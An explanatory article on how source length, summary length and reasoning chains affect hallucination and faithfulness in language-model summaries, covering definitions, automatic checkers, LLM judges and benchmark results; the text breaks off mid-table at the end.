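# How context length and reasoning chains affect hallucination and faithfulness in generated text

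## Faithfulness, hallucination, context and reasoning chains

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to summarise documents such as reports, contracts and meeting notes, and to answer questions about them. The output usually reads well, but some of it may have no basis in the document, which researchers call the source. An output is faithful to the degree that the source supports its statements. A hallucination is a statement that contradicts the source or has no support in it. How often models hallucinate can depend on the length of the source, the length of the output, and the working text that many current models produce before they answer.

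### How a model reads and writes

Models process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces, and the number of tokens per word differs between models. According to the website AI Toolbox, Anthropic's recent Claude models use about 1.8 tokens per word, while the site's figure for Google's Gemini models works out to about 1.3. At those rates, a 100,000-word report would be roughly 180,000 tokens on Claude and 133,000 on Gemini, so two studies that both tested "100,000 tokens" may have used sources of rather different length.

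Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network. To write a token, a transformer passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, in which every position in the text draws information from the positions before it. The network computes a weight for each of those tokens, the weights sum to one, and the position takes in a mixture in those proportions. After the last layer the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. If $x$ is the source together with the instruction, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is

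$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

The probability a model assigns to each token depends on the source and on everything the model has already written. The model processes both through the same attention step, and generation includes no separate step that compares a finished sentence with the source before the next one starts. If the model writes a wrong date in its first sentence, it predicts the rest of the text partly from that date.

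The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in and produce in one pass. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* describes it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. The two limits add up to the full window because input and output share it.

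Anthropic also likens the window to a "working memory", which in psychology means a limited capacity to hold and manipulate the information needed for a current task. The comparison is loose. The window size is the amount of text that fits, but Anthropic warns on the same page that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. A model's effective context length is the longest input at which it still meets a chosen score on a chosen task, and this may be much shorter than the window.

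### What counts as a hallucination

Take this invented notice as the source:

> The Oslo tram company will close Line 12 for repairs from 3 June to 28 June. Replacement buses will run every ten minutes. Two stops, Harbour Street and the hospital, will not reopen.

Suppose that the notice is accurate and that a model summarises it in four sentences.

| Summary sentence | Does the notice support it? | Is it true? | What it illustrates |
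|---|---|---|---|
| "Line 12 will close for repairs in June." | Yes | Yes | Supported statement |
| "Replacement buses will run every twenty minutes." | No, the notice gives ten | No | Contradiction |
| "Oslo is the capital of Norway." | No, the notice is silent on this | Yes | Unsupported addition |
| "The Harbour Street stop will not reopen." | Yes | Yes | Omission of the hospital stop |

The sentence about Norway shows how faithfulness differs from factuality, the degree to which statements are true of the world. An atlas confirms the sentence, but nothing in the notice supports it. Conversely, if the company misprinted its notice and the buses really run every fifteen minutes, a summary that gives ten minutes is faithful but false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a user asks where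 they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated because its answer contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

Omitting the hospital stop is a different kind of failure. The summary would serve a passenger going to the hospital badly, even though the notice supports every word of the sentence. An omission is not counted as a hallucination because it adds no false statement, so a model can lower its hallucination count by writing less. But a small change in wording can turn an omission into a contradiction. For example, "Only the Harbour Street stop will close for good" would contradict the notice.

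If a user asks how often the buses run, a model that finds "every ten minutes" in the notice and reports it has succeeded at grounding. If the user asks what the repairs will cost, the notice does not contain the answer, so the model should say that the answer is absent or decline to answer, which is called abstention. Giving a specific sum would be a fabrication. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, define a faithful model as one that answers correctly when the text contains enough information and abstains when it does not. They gave 39 models the same questions with and without the key information, and most of the models tended to answer even without it. Some of these unsupported answers were correct because the models had learned the fact in training. The researchers call this "internal knowledge leakage", and it is the question-answering counterpart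 of the sentence about Norway.

All of this concerns abstractive summarisation, which condenses the source and restates it in new words. An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, so it has little room to invent, though it can mislead by taking a sentence out of context. Restating is riskier, even when a model adds no outside material. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In a chat, Robert offers to collect some balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. A model's summary had Robert "providing the address of the store". The people, the shop and the address all come from the chat, but the summary reverses who gives the address to whom.

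### The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Many papers sort hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, labels that go back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from neural systems and one by the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators marked the words that the article did not support. They did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article.

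In their scheme, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article described him as a likely rival in the mayoral race. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that is not in the source, such as the year of that election.

All three annotators found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries and in 77% of the journalists' own. The journalists had written their summaries as introductions to their articles and included facts that the rest of the article left out, and the systems had been trained on such sentences. The systems' additions were much worse, however. For the best system, 73% of summaries were unfaithful, and the annotators confirmed only about one in nine of those as true. The researchers presumed the journalists' additions to be true and did not check them. Intrinsic errors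 were also more common in the systems' summaries, at 17% to 20% against 7% for the journalists.

Those systems are obsolete, and their error rates are no guide to current models. The figure for the journalists still matters because it shows that most of a set of competent human summaries can fail a strict test of faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues held that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. That seems a reasonable standard for a news digest, but it suits a contract or a patient's file much less well, because the reader needs to know what the document itself contains.

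The definitions of these labels have since changed. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something that can't be checked against the source. Bang and colleagues redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data, and they count unsupported statements about a supplied text as intrinsic. "Oslo is the capital of Norway" is therefore extrinsic under the 2020 definition but, on a plain reading, intrinsic under theirs. The choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark (a standard test) measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported" are less ambiguous.

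### Reasoning chains and thinking budgets

A reasoning chain is text that a model writes between reading the source and giving its final answer. For the tram notice, it might list the dates, the buses and the two stops before the summary. If $r$ is the chain, the model predicts each token of the answer from $x$, $r$ and the answer so far. A chain can help because the model can attend to the intermediate results in it, but it can also do harm because any mistake in it becomes part of the context too.

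The simplest way to get a reasoning chain is to ask for one in the prompt, for example by telling the model to list the key facts and then write the summary. This is called chain-of-thought prompting. A pipeline instead splits the work over several calls, with software passing the text from one call to the next. Huang and colleagues describe "critique-and-refine" pipelines, in which one step writes a summary, another criticizes it, and a further step revises it in response. This process takes considerable time and computing.

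Developers can also train a model, called a reasoning model, to write a chain without being asked. They usually use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. In their survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that this training changes the model's parameters, while a prompt does not. An experimenter who adds "think step by step" to a prompt is still testing the same model. But a reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in training data and rewards too, so an experimenter who compares them cannot attribute any difference in hallucinations to the chain alone.

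Researchers can no longer make the cleanest comparison, running the same model with reasoning on and off, on several leading systems. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models whose reasoning users cannot turn off, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set its reasoning effort to "none".

Users can still adjust how much a model reasons before answering by setting a thinking budget, which limits or steers the amount. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the budget is a number of tokens between 128 and 32,768, and Google warns that the model may overshoot or undershoot it. Newer models mostly take a level such as "low" or "high" and adjust their reasoning to the task. OpenAI reports that reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the difficulty of the problem. The budget is therefore a poor measure of how much a model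 reasoned, and the token count that the provider reports afterwards is a better one.

Outside researchers can measure the length of a reasoning chain more easily than they can read it. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI does not return the raw text either. To look for errors inside chains, researchers have to use models that expose the raw text.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

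Research on reasoning chains uses "faithful" in a second sense. Yu and colleagues distinguish source faithfulness, which means that the supplied evidence supports a claim, from process faithfulness, which means that the displayed reasoning reflects what determined the answer.

A reasoning chain can be faithful to how the model produced a summary even when the summary is unfaithful to its source, and the reverse can also happen. In the first case, the model might misread the notice as "every twenty minutes" in its chain and repeat the error in the summary because of it. In the second, the summary might correctly give ten minutes, but the model would have written the same thing whatever its chain contained, so the chain does not explain the summary.

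A person or a program can check an output against its source by comparing the two texts, but checking whether a reasoning chain drove the answer requires altering the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. A model whose chains often misstate its reasons may therefore still write reliable summaries, and accurate summaries do not show that the chains behind them are faithful.

### Input length, output length and amount of reasoning

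Input length is the number of tokens in the prompt, nearly all of them source text. Output length is the number of tokens or words in the final answer, excluding the reasoning chain. The amount of reasoning is the number of tokens in that chain. Experiments designed to vary one of these often vary another too.

Longer sources tend to produce longer summaries, which have more sentences that could contain errors. If, for illustration, each sentence independently had a 2% chance of containing a hallucination, a five-sentence summary would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a twenty-sentence summary about 33%. In an experiment where summaries grew this much with their sources, the share of flawed summaries would more than triple, even if the model handled long sources as well as short ones. Fixing the summary length removes this problem but creates a milder one, because the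 model must leave out more of a long source, which makes it harder to choose what to include.

The effects of reasoning and input length are hard to separate because the reasoning chain also occupies the context window. A model that reads a 10,000-token source, reasons for 8,000 tokens and writes a 300-token summary has nearly 18,300 tokens of context by the last word, almost half of them its own text. If long contexts themselves cause errors, a long chain could add to the errors it was meant to reduce. Settings can make the effects even harder to separate. Anthropic's effort control scales the whole response, so an experimenter who lowers it to reduce reasoning may also get a shorter summary.

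Length also differs from load, which is the number of separate items a model must keep track of at once to do a task. Tracking thirty trams as they swap routes in a one-page timetable is a heavier load than finding the publication date of a fifty-page report, even though the timetable is much shorter.

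## How faithfulness is measured, and how the measures fail on long texts

A person can check a summary against a news article in a few minutes, but to check a summary of a novel they have to read the novel. Researchers who study long texts therefore leave most of the checking to software. The software also makes mistakes, and it may make more on longer texts, so a rise in measured hallucinations can come from the summaries, the software, or both.

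### Entailment models

Most automatic checkers build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). A trained classifier assigns probabilities to three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither). If the premise is "Replacement buses will run every ten minutes", a good classifier should assign most of the probability to contradiction for the hypothesis "Buses will run every twenty minutes" and to neutral for "Oslo is the capital of Norway".

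SummaC (2022) runs such a classifier on every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence and combines the scores. AlignScore (2023) compares larger chunks of text. It was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering and paraphrasing (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*). MiniCheck's developers (2024) used GPT-4 to write hallucinated examples because human-labelled training data were scarce (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*).

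Many of these classifiers can process at most 512 tokens, which is less than a page, so the checker has to cut a long source into passages, and this loses information. In the tram notice, "The hospital stop on Line 12 will not reopen" is faithful, but the source sentence about the stops does not mention Line 12. A checker that looks at one source sentence at a time would not find full support for the claim.

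### Atomic facts

A summary sentence may also be only partly right, which a single score doesn't show. Many checkers therefore split the summary into atomic facts, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) defines as short statements that each contain a single piece of information. FActScore, an early measure of this type, is the share of these facts that are supported by a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. It therefore measures factuality, but the same calculation measures faithfulness if the facts are checked against the source document instead.

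Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *FIZZ*, describe a full procedure:

1. Replace pronouns in both texts with names, because entailment classifiers often fail to match the two.
2. Have a language model split each summary sentence into facts.
3. Discard any fact that the summary itself does not entail. The language model sometimes adds its own: from a sentence about a mass that had risen above the sea, it produced "The mass is a noun".
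4. Compare each remaining fact with every source sentence and keep the highest entailment score.
5. If even the best match does not look like entailment, try again with up to three adjacent source sentences together.

The same group used a similar measure on longer summaries, as Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, explain. Suppose that summary sentence $s_i$ contains the facts $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{iN_i}$ and that the source $D$ consists of the passages $d_1, \dots, d_M$. Then

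$$b_{ij} = \max_{1 \le m \le M} E(d_m, a_{ij}), \qquad F_i = \frac{b_{i1} + b_{i2} + \dots + b_{iN_i}}{N_i},$$

where $E(d_m, a_{ij})$ is the classifier's entailment score for the fact given one passage, $b_{ij}$ is the fact's best score over all passages, and $F_i$ is the faithfulness of the sentence.

If the two facts in the summary sentence "Line 12 will close in June, and buses will run every twenty minutes" get best scores of 0.96 and 0.04, the sentence scores 0.50, their average. FIZZ instead gives the whole summary the score of its worst fact, which here is 0.04.

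Neither rule separates contradictions from unsupported additions, since both get low entailment scores. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) subtracts each claim's highest contradiction score from its highest entailment score. A claim about something the source never mentions scores near zero, and a contradicted claim scores below zero. The method flags the whole response if any claim scores zero or less. It is designed for audits, where one false statement can invalidate a document, but each extra claim also makes a summary more likely to be flagged.

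If a metric keeps each fact's best score over all passages, a longer source offers more chances of a spurious match, because adding passages can raise the maximum but never lower it. The metric can also score a true statement about a whole chapter too low if no single passage entails it.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, show that scores can change even when the source and the summary's meaning stay the same. They scored summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers with six metrics. For each summary sentence, their system retrieved the most similar source sentences, scored the summary sentence against each, and kept the highest score. When they added two neighbouring sentences on either side of each retrieved one, AlignScore's average for the court judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64, while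 the scores from SummaC's two versions barely changed. Rewording the summaries without changing their meaning also shifted the scores, and logically equivalent negations caused particular trouble.

On the judgments and stories, the metrics generally gave lower scores to broad claims that resembled many parts of the source. This could bias a comparison across lengths, because a summary of fixed size has to generalise more when the source is longer. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, so they could not tell whether the broad claims scored lower because they were harder to verify or because they were more often wrong.

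### Coverage and faithfulness

When the input consists of several documents, it is tempting to score the summary against each one separately. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, explain why this goes wrong. They imagine five documents with no overlap and a summary of five sentences, each perfectly faithful to a different document. Let $M(d_i, s_j)$ be 1 if document $d_i$ supports sentence $s_j$ and 0 if it does not. Each document supports one sentence out of five, so the summary scores 20% on every document, even though it contains no errors:

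$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} M(d_i, s_j) = 0.2 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \max_{i}\, M(d_i, s_j) = 1.$$

The 20% measures coverage, or how much of the summary draws on a given document. With ten documents and ten sentences, the score would be 10%, so faithfulness would seem to fall as the input grew. Taking the maximum over documents first, as on the right, removes this problem by matching each sentence with the document that best supports it. A sentence that combines facts from two documents can still fail, because neither document supports all of it.

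Coverage is worth measuring separately from faithfulness, and *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both. For coverage, a language model writes 6 to 12 questions about the source, and the score depends on how many the summary can answer. For faithfulness, the model writes questions about the summary, answers them from both texts, and compares the answers. On long documents, the scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, with rank correlations of up to 0.74 for coverage and 0.68 for consistency. However, 12 questions can cover only a small part of the longest document tested, which had 27,000 words.

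### Language models as judges, and human annotators

A large language model can also be given the source and the summary and asked to judge whether the summary is faithful. Such a judge can read the whole source at once and combine evidence from distant parts of it. But it is slow and expensive, and Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that judges may favour their own output and hallucinate while evaluating.

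Researchers test a checker by comparing its judgments with those of human annotators. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, to mark the unsupported words in 750 summaries (ten models each summarized 75 passages). The annotators could label a hallucination "unwanted", "benign" if it was unsupported but true or reasonable, or "questionable" if people might disagree about it.

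Even these specialists often disagreed before discussion, when their agreement was as low as 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion it reached 0.749 on the clear cases, and it was lower when borderline labels were included. These disagreements arose over short passages, half of which had between 106 and 380 words. Wan and colleagues call human annotation of long-form summaries expensive and unreliable.

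The usual score for a checker is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries it flags and the share of faithful ones it passes. A checker that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On FaithBench, the best checker scored 62.3%, and most scored near 50%. Bao and colleagues made the benchmark hard by design, choosing from Vectara's public hallucination leaderboard passages on which popular checkers disagreed.

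Tamber and colleagues improved on this with FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article along with the annotators' marks. With OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort, it scored 84.0% on FaithBench's clear cases, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. The judge missed 74 of the 396 summaries that annotators had labelled unwanted and flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. Its labels therefore give a hallucination rate of 58%, compared with 66% from the annotators' labels. FaithJudge also needs human annotations for every article it covers, which would be expensive for book-length sources.

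In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested judges that decided whether an answer was faithful to a reference text. Reasoning before the verdict generally raised overall accuracy, but judges that answered directly caught more hallucinations when false alarms were limited to at most 1% of faithful answers. One fine-tuned judge that reasoned first caught 83% of hallucinations at its normal setting, with false alarms on 17% of faithful answers, but only 35% under the 1% limit. Reasoning pushed judges towards near-certainty even when they were wrong, which made their errors hard to filter out.

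### How accuracy changes with source length

To test the checkers on longer texts, Wan and colleagues gathered eight human-annotated datasets whose average source lengths range from about 770 to 7,600 words. GPT-4o, reading the full source, had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 64.1%. MiniCheck reached 63.3% when it scored each document separately and the highest score was used.

GPT-4o's results showed no simple relationship with source length. It scored 52% on the news articles, the shortest sources, and 77% on stories of nearly 6,000 words. But the datasets also differ in subject, the systems that wrote the summaries, and how people annotated them, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length.

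Wan and colleagues also reordered the documents in each input, putting those most similar to the summary first, in the middle or last. On the news articles, which were originally in random order, moving the most similar ones to the front raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52.2% to 60.0%. This 7.8-point shift was the largest, and chance may explain part of it, since the dataset has only 90 summaries. The average shift was between 3 and 4 points. The researchers therefore recommend scoring each document separately and taking the highest score. This method does not depend on the order, and it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than a point.

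Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*. They gave five open models a claim and the evidence needed to judge it, then padded the prompt to between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They also tried the evidence in eleven positions. Accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew, and it was lower when the evidence was in the middle.

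On FEVEROUS, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B was right 62% of the time with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. When the same evidence was in the middle of a 16,384-token prompt, its accuracy fell to 52%, worse than with no evidence. With the evidence in the middle, the larger and newer Qwen3-32B stayed between 76% and 83% across prompt lengths, and it was least accurate at 4,096 tokens. The effect of prompt length therefore depends heavily on the model doing the checking, and accuracy does not always fall steadily as prompts get longer.

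Checkers with short windows fail more simply, because the evidence falls outside the window. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two detectors on 337 responses, half with inserted hallucinations, about documents that averaged 17,500 tokens. A detector with an 8,000-token window had to cut off part of the text in 95% of cases, and it caught 6% of the hallucinations. A version with a 32,000-token window, which could fit the whole document, caught 55%.

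The checkers that Liu, Halder and colleagues tested already performed poorly on book chapters of about 5,100 tokens. GPT-4o-mini as a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 57.4%. RefChecker, which used the same model to extract claims and check each one, reached 54.0%, and a small model trained for the task reached 67.2%. However, GPT-4o had produced the hallucinations on request, by adding an invented sentence or rewriting one to contradict the original. Errors that models make unprompted may be easier or harder to detect.

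*LongNovel* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on judges. This benchmark has 600 test summaries of Chinese and English fiction, with source texts of four lengths. Half of the summaries contain hallucinations. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the judges. Fine-tuning means additional training, here on the benchmark's own examples.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
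|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

The paper concludes that performance falls as sources get longer, but its results support this only for some judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 9 points between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-v4-flash lost nothing and GPT-5.2-chat showed no clear trend. The two longest sets have only 100 summaries each, so the confidence intervals are wide. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% interval is 58% to 76% for Claude and 75% to 90% for DeepSeek. The paper attributes results as poor as MiniCheck's to failures to return a valid verdict, which it counts as errors. The fine-tuned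 Qwen model held up at 100,000 tokens, although its training examples stopped at the 32,000-token level.

Several features of the benchmark limit what it can show about length. Longer sources had longer target summaries, from 900 to 1,500 words, so a judge had more to check as well as more to read. Other language models supplied many of the labels, and two people validated 204 of the test summaries. They agreed well (0.902), but they compared each hallucinated summary with a clean counterpart, which is easier than judging one summary alone.

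Splitting the judge's task into smaller pieces did not reliably help. In one experiment, *LongNovel* matched short segments of each summary with passages from the novel and passed the summary only if every segment passed. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3's score fell from 68% to roughly chance with this method, while GPT-5.2-chat's rose from 81% to 83%. According to the paper, a weaker judge makes more errors per decision, and these accumulate over many decisions.

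### Errors per claim and errors per summary

Errors in the summaries themselves accumulate in the same way, as in the earlier example of five and twenty sentences. In general, if each claim is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a summary of $n$ claims contains at least one error is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each claim has a probability $p = 1\%$ of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a summary contains at least one error is 9.6% for 10 claims and 39.5% for 50. This is a fourfold rise at a constant error rate per claim. Real errors are not fully independent. For example, a model that confuses two characters may repeat the mistake in several claims. This clustering makes the share of summaries with an error lower than the calculation gives.

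An imperfect checker makes the distortion much worse. Suppose 1% of claims are false, and the checker catches 80% of false claims but wrongly flags 5% of true ones. It then flags a proportion $q = 0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 5.75\%$ of all claims, and most of the flagged claims are true.

| Claims per summary | Average number of errors | Summaries with at least one error | Summaries with at least one flag |
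|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 44.7% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39.5% | 94.8% |

A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that long summaries are nearly always unfaithful.

Reporting errors per claim avoids this, but the number of claims depends on how the checker splits the text. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) compared FIZZ with *FENICE* (2024), another checker that extracts claims and tests them for entailment. On the same news summaries, FENICE usually extracted three to six claims and FIZZ many more. If a summary has one wrong date, the error rate is 25% with four claims and 8% with twelve. Error rates per claim are therefore comparable only when the same method split the texts.

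### What a comparison across lengths must hold constant

Bernardelle and colleagues used the cleanest design. They kept the claims and evidence the same and varied only the amount of surrounding text and the position of the evidence, so that they could separate the effect of length from that of position. However, unrelated filler may be easier to ignore than the rest of a real document. The design also suits questions better than summaries, because a longer report usually has more to summarise.

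For summaries, a researcher can either fix the number of claims or report it with the error rate per claim. The document type, instructions, model, splitting method, evidence passage size and rule for combining scores should be the same at every length. The researcher should also report coverage, because the error rate does not count omissions.

Using the same checker throughout is necessary but does not make its accuracy constant. Someone has to compare it with human labels at each length, at least on a sample. If it catches a share $s$ of false claims and wrongly flags a share $f$ of true ones, the true error rate follows from the flagged share $q$:

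$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example above, this gives $(0.0575 - 0.05)/(0.80 - 0.05) = 1\%$, which is the correct rate. But if the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 6% on longer sources and the researcher still used 5%, the estimate would more than double, to about 2.3%, even though the summaries hadn't changed. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating documents from known facts, so they can check the answers without a judge.

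## Longer sources and longer summaries

In summarisation experiments, longer sources did not consistently increase hallucination. Faithfulness fell for some kinds of document, rose for others and often hardly changed. It varied more consistently with position in the summary, and the last part was usually the least faithful. Some models were also less faithful overall when they wrote longer summaries. Most of the sources were under about 10,000 tokens, less than 1% of the context window of a current model such as GPT-6 Astra.

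### Adding documents to the source

Wan and colleagues tested the effect of source length by having six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, summarise one document, then the same document plus a second, and so on, up to five in most datasets. In the PubMed and ArXiv datasets of scientific papers, each "document" was a section of one paper. The prompts generally asked for a fixed number of sentences, such as six for ArXiv and ten for news, so the summaries did not get longer as the sources did. The checker MiniCheck scored each summary sentence against the document that best supported it.

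On PubMed and ArXiv, faithfulness fell at first as sources grew longer, then recovered once they passed a certain length. On MultiNews, a set of news articles, it rose for most models. It fell on MultiXScience, where five scientific abstracts come to only about 800 words. The paper gives these results as curves without numbers, so the size of the changes is hard to judge.

Wan and colleagues suggest that a model may "switch modes" once the input reaches a certain length and focus on the documents nearest the end. That would explain the recovery, but other things changed along with length. Scientific papers often end with a section that restates the findings, and a model can probably summarise such a section more faithfully than a description of methods. The scoring may also have contributed to the recovery, because best-match scores favour longer sources.

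In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models for a bullet-point list of what a set of documents said on a given topic. They increased the set from two documents to ten, each about 750 words long. The documents were artificial news articles and conversations built around known facts, so the researchers had a list of the points a correct summary should contain. As the number of documents rose, the models reported a smaller share of those points. The share of bullet points that matched nothing on the list mostly changed by no more than 5%, although for Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose by up to 10%.

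The researchers count every unmatched point as a hallucination, which gives rates of up to 45% for news and 75% for conversations, but most of these points were faithful to the documents. When the team read more than 700 bullet points from two-document summaries, most of the errors they found were off-topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. Of GPT-4o's 55 errors on news in the basic version of the task, 12 distorted something in the source, and the annotators classed none as contradicted or unsupported.

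The number of documents mattered more when the requested topic was missing from all of them. The models had instructions to reply "No insights found" in that case, but GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time and GPT-4o up to 44%. Models generally did this more often as the number of documents grew. Llama 3.1 70B was the most reliable. On news it abstained 71% of the time on average, and extra documents lowered its rate by less than 8%. When the documents did cover the topic, a longer source mainly led to omissions.

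### Where the key material is in the source

Wan and colleagues also asked whether models summarise some parts of a source more faithfully than others. They matched each summary sentence to the document that supported it best and averaged the faithfulness scores by document position. On ArXiv, PubMed and MultiNews, sentences about the middle documents were generally less faithful than sentences about the first or last ones. The Mixtral models, however, were most faithful to the beginning, and there was no clear dip in the middle on DiverseSumm, where ten articles cover the same news event and the prompt asks for a synthesis. On SummHay, a set of 100 documents, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to the middle documents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to them.

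This method handles invented sentences poorly, because they have no true place in the source and it assigns each one to the document it most resembles. A separate program that matches summary sentences to source sentences gave similar curves, which is some reassurance.

For a more direct test, the researchers reordered the documents, as they had when testing checkers. They placed the documents most similar to a reference summary first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarise each version. The table gives the faithfulness scores out of 100.

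| Dataset | Average source length (words) | Original order | Key documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | 805 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| PubMed | 2,850 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 4,926 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| ArXiv | 5,826 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| SummHay | 87,913 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst place for key material on MultiNews and MultiXScience, but the best, by small margins, on both sets of scientific papers. On SummHay, moving the key documents from the beginning to the end raised the score by 21.9 points, with the same documents and total length. This result comes from one model on one dataset, but SummHay is the only source in the table that comes near 100,000 tokens. A researcher who compares short and long sources without controlling for the position of key material could find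 that length helps or hurts, depending on the order of the documents.

### Where the errors are in the summary

Yang and colleagues varied source length from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 1,000. They asked for a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one whose length rose with the source, from 200–250 words at 1,000 tokens to 1,600–2,000 words at 8,000. They tested four small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini.

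The models often wrote much less than the prompt requested. For 7,000-token sources, the prompt asked for at least 1,400 words, but the models averaged between 751 and 925. Many long outputs also repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, and the researchers excluded those outputs. The results therefore describe long summaries that came out reasonably well, and may understate how bad long summaries can be.

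Overall faithfulness showed no trend with length when GPT-4 checked Llama's long summaries of Wikipedia articles sentence by sentence. Scores were 83.3% at 1,000 tokens, 78.9% (the lowest) at 3,000 and 86.8% (the highest) at 8,000. If the error rate is constant, longer summaries still contain more errors in total.

To find out where the errors were, the researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the entailment scores of the atomic facts in each. If $B_1, \dots, B_5$ are these averages, their "sensitivity" is the drop from the first four parts to the last, in points:

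$$100 \times \left( \frac{B_1 + B_2 + B_3 + B_4}{4} - B_5 \right).$$

For Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia sources, the five averages were 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67. The sensitivity is the mean of the first four, 0.76, minus the fifth, or 9 points. A positive value means the end is less faithful than the rest. The averages come from a classifier's scores, so 0.67 does not mean a third of the facts were false.

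The last fifth of the long Wikipedia summaries scored lowest or tied for lowest at all eight source lengths for Llama and GPT-4o mini, and at seven for Qwen. For Mistral, the last fifth scored lowest at only two lengths. Llama's summaries of scientific papers and government reports also got worse at the end at every length. Belem and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to decline down their bullet-point lists for all five models. The opening points were often weak too, because the models began with general remarks.

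Yang and colleagues conclude that the drop gets worse in long summaries. Their figures support this only for some models. The table averages the published Wikipedia scores over the eight source lengths.

| Model | Average score, short summaries | Average score, long summaries | Sensitivity, short | Sensitivity, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
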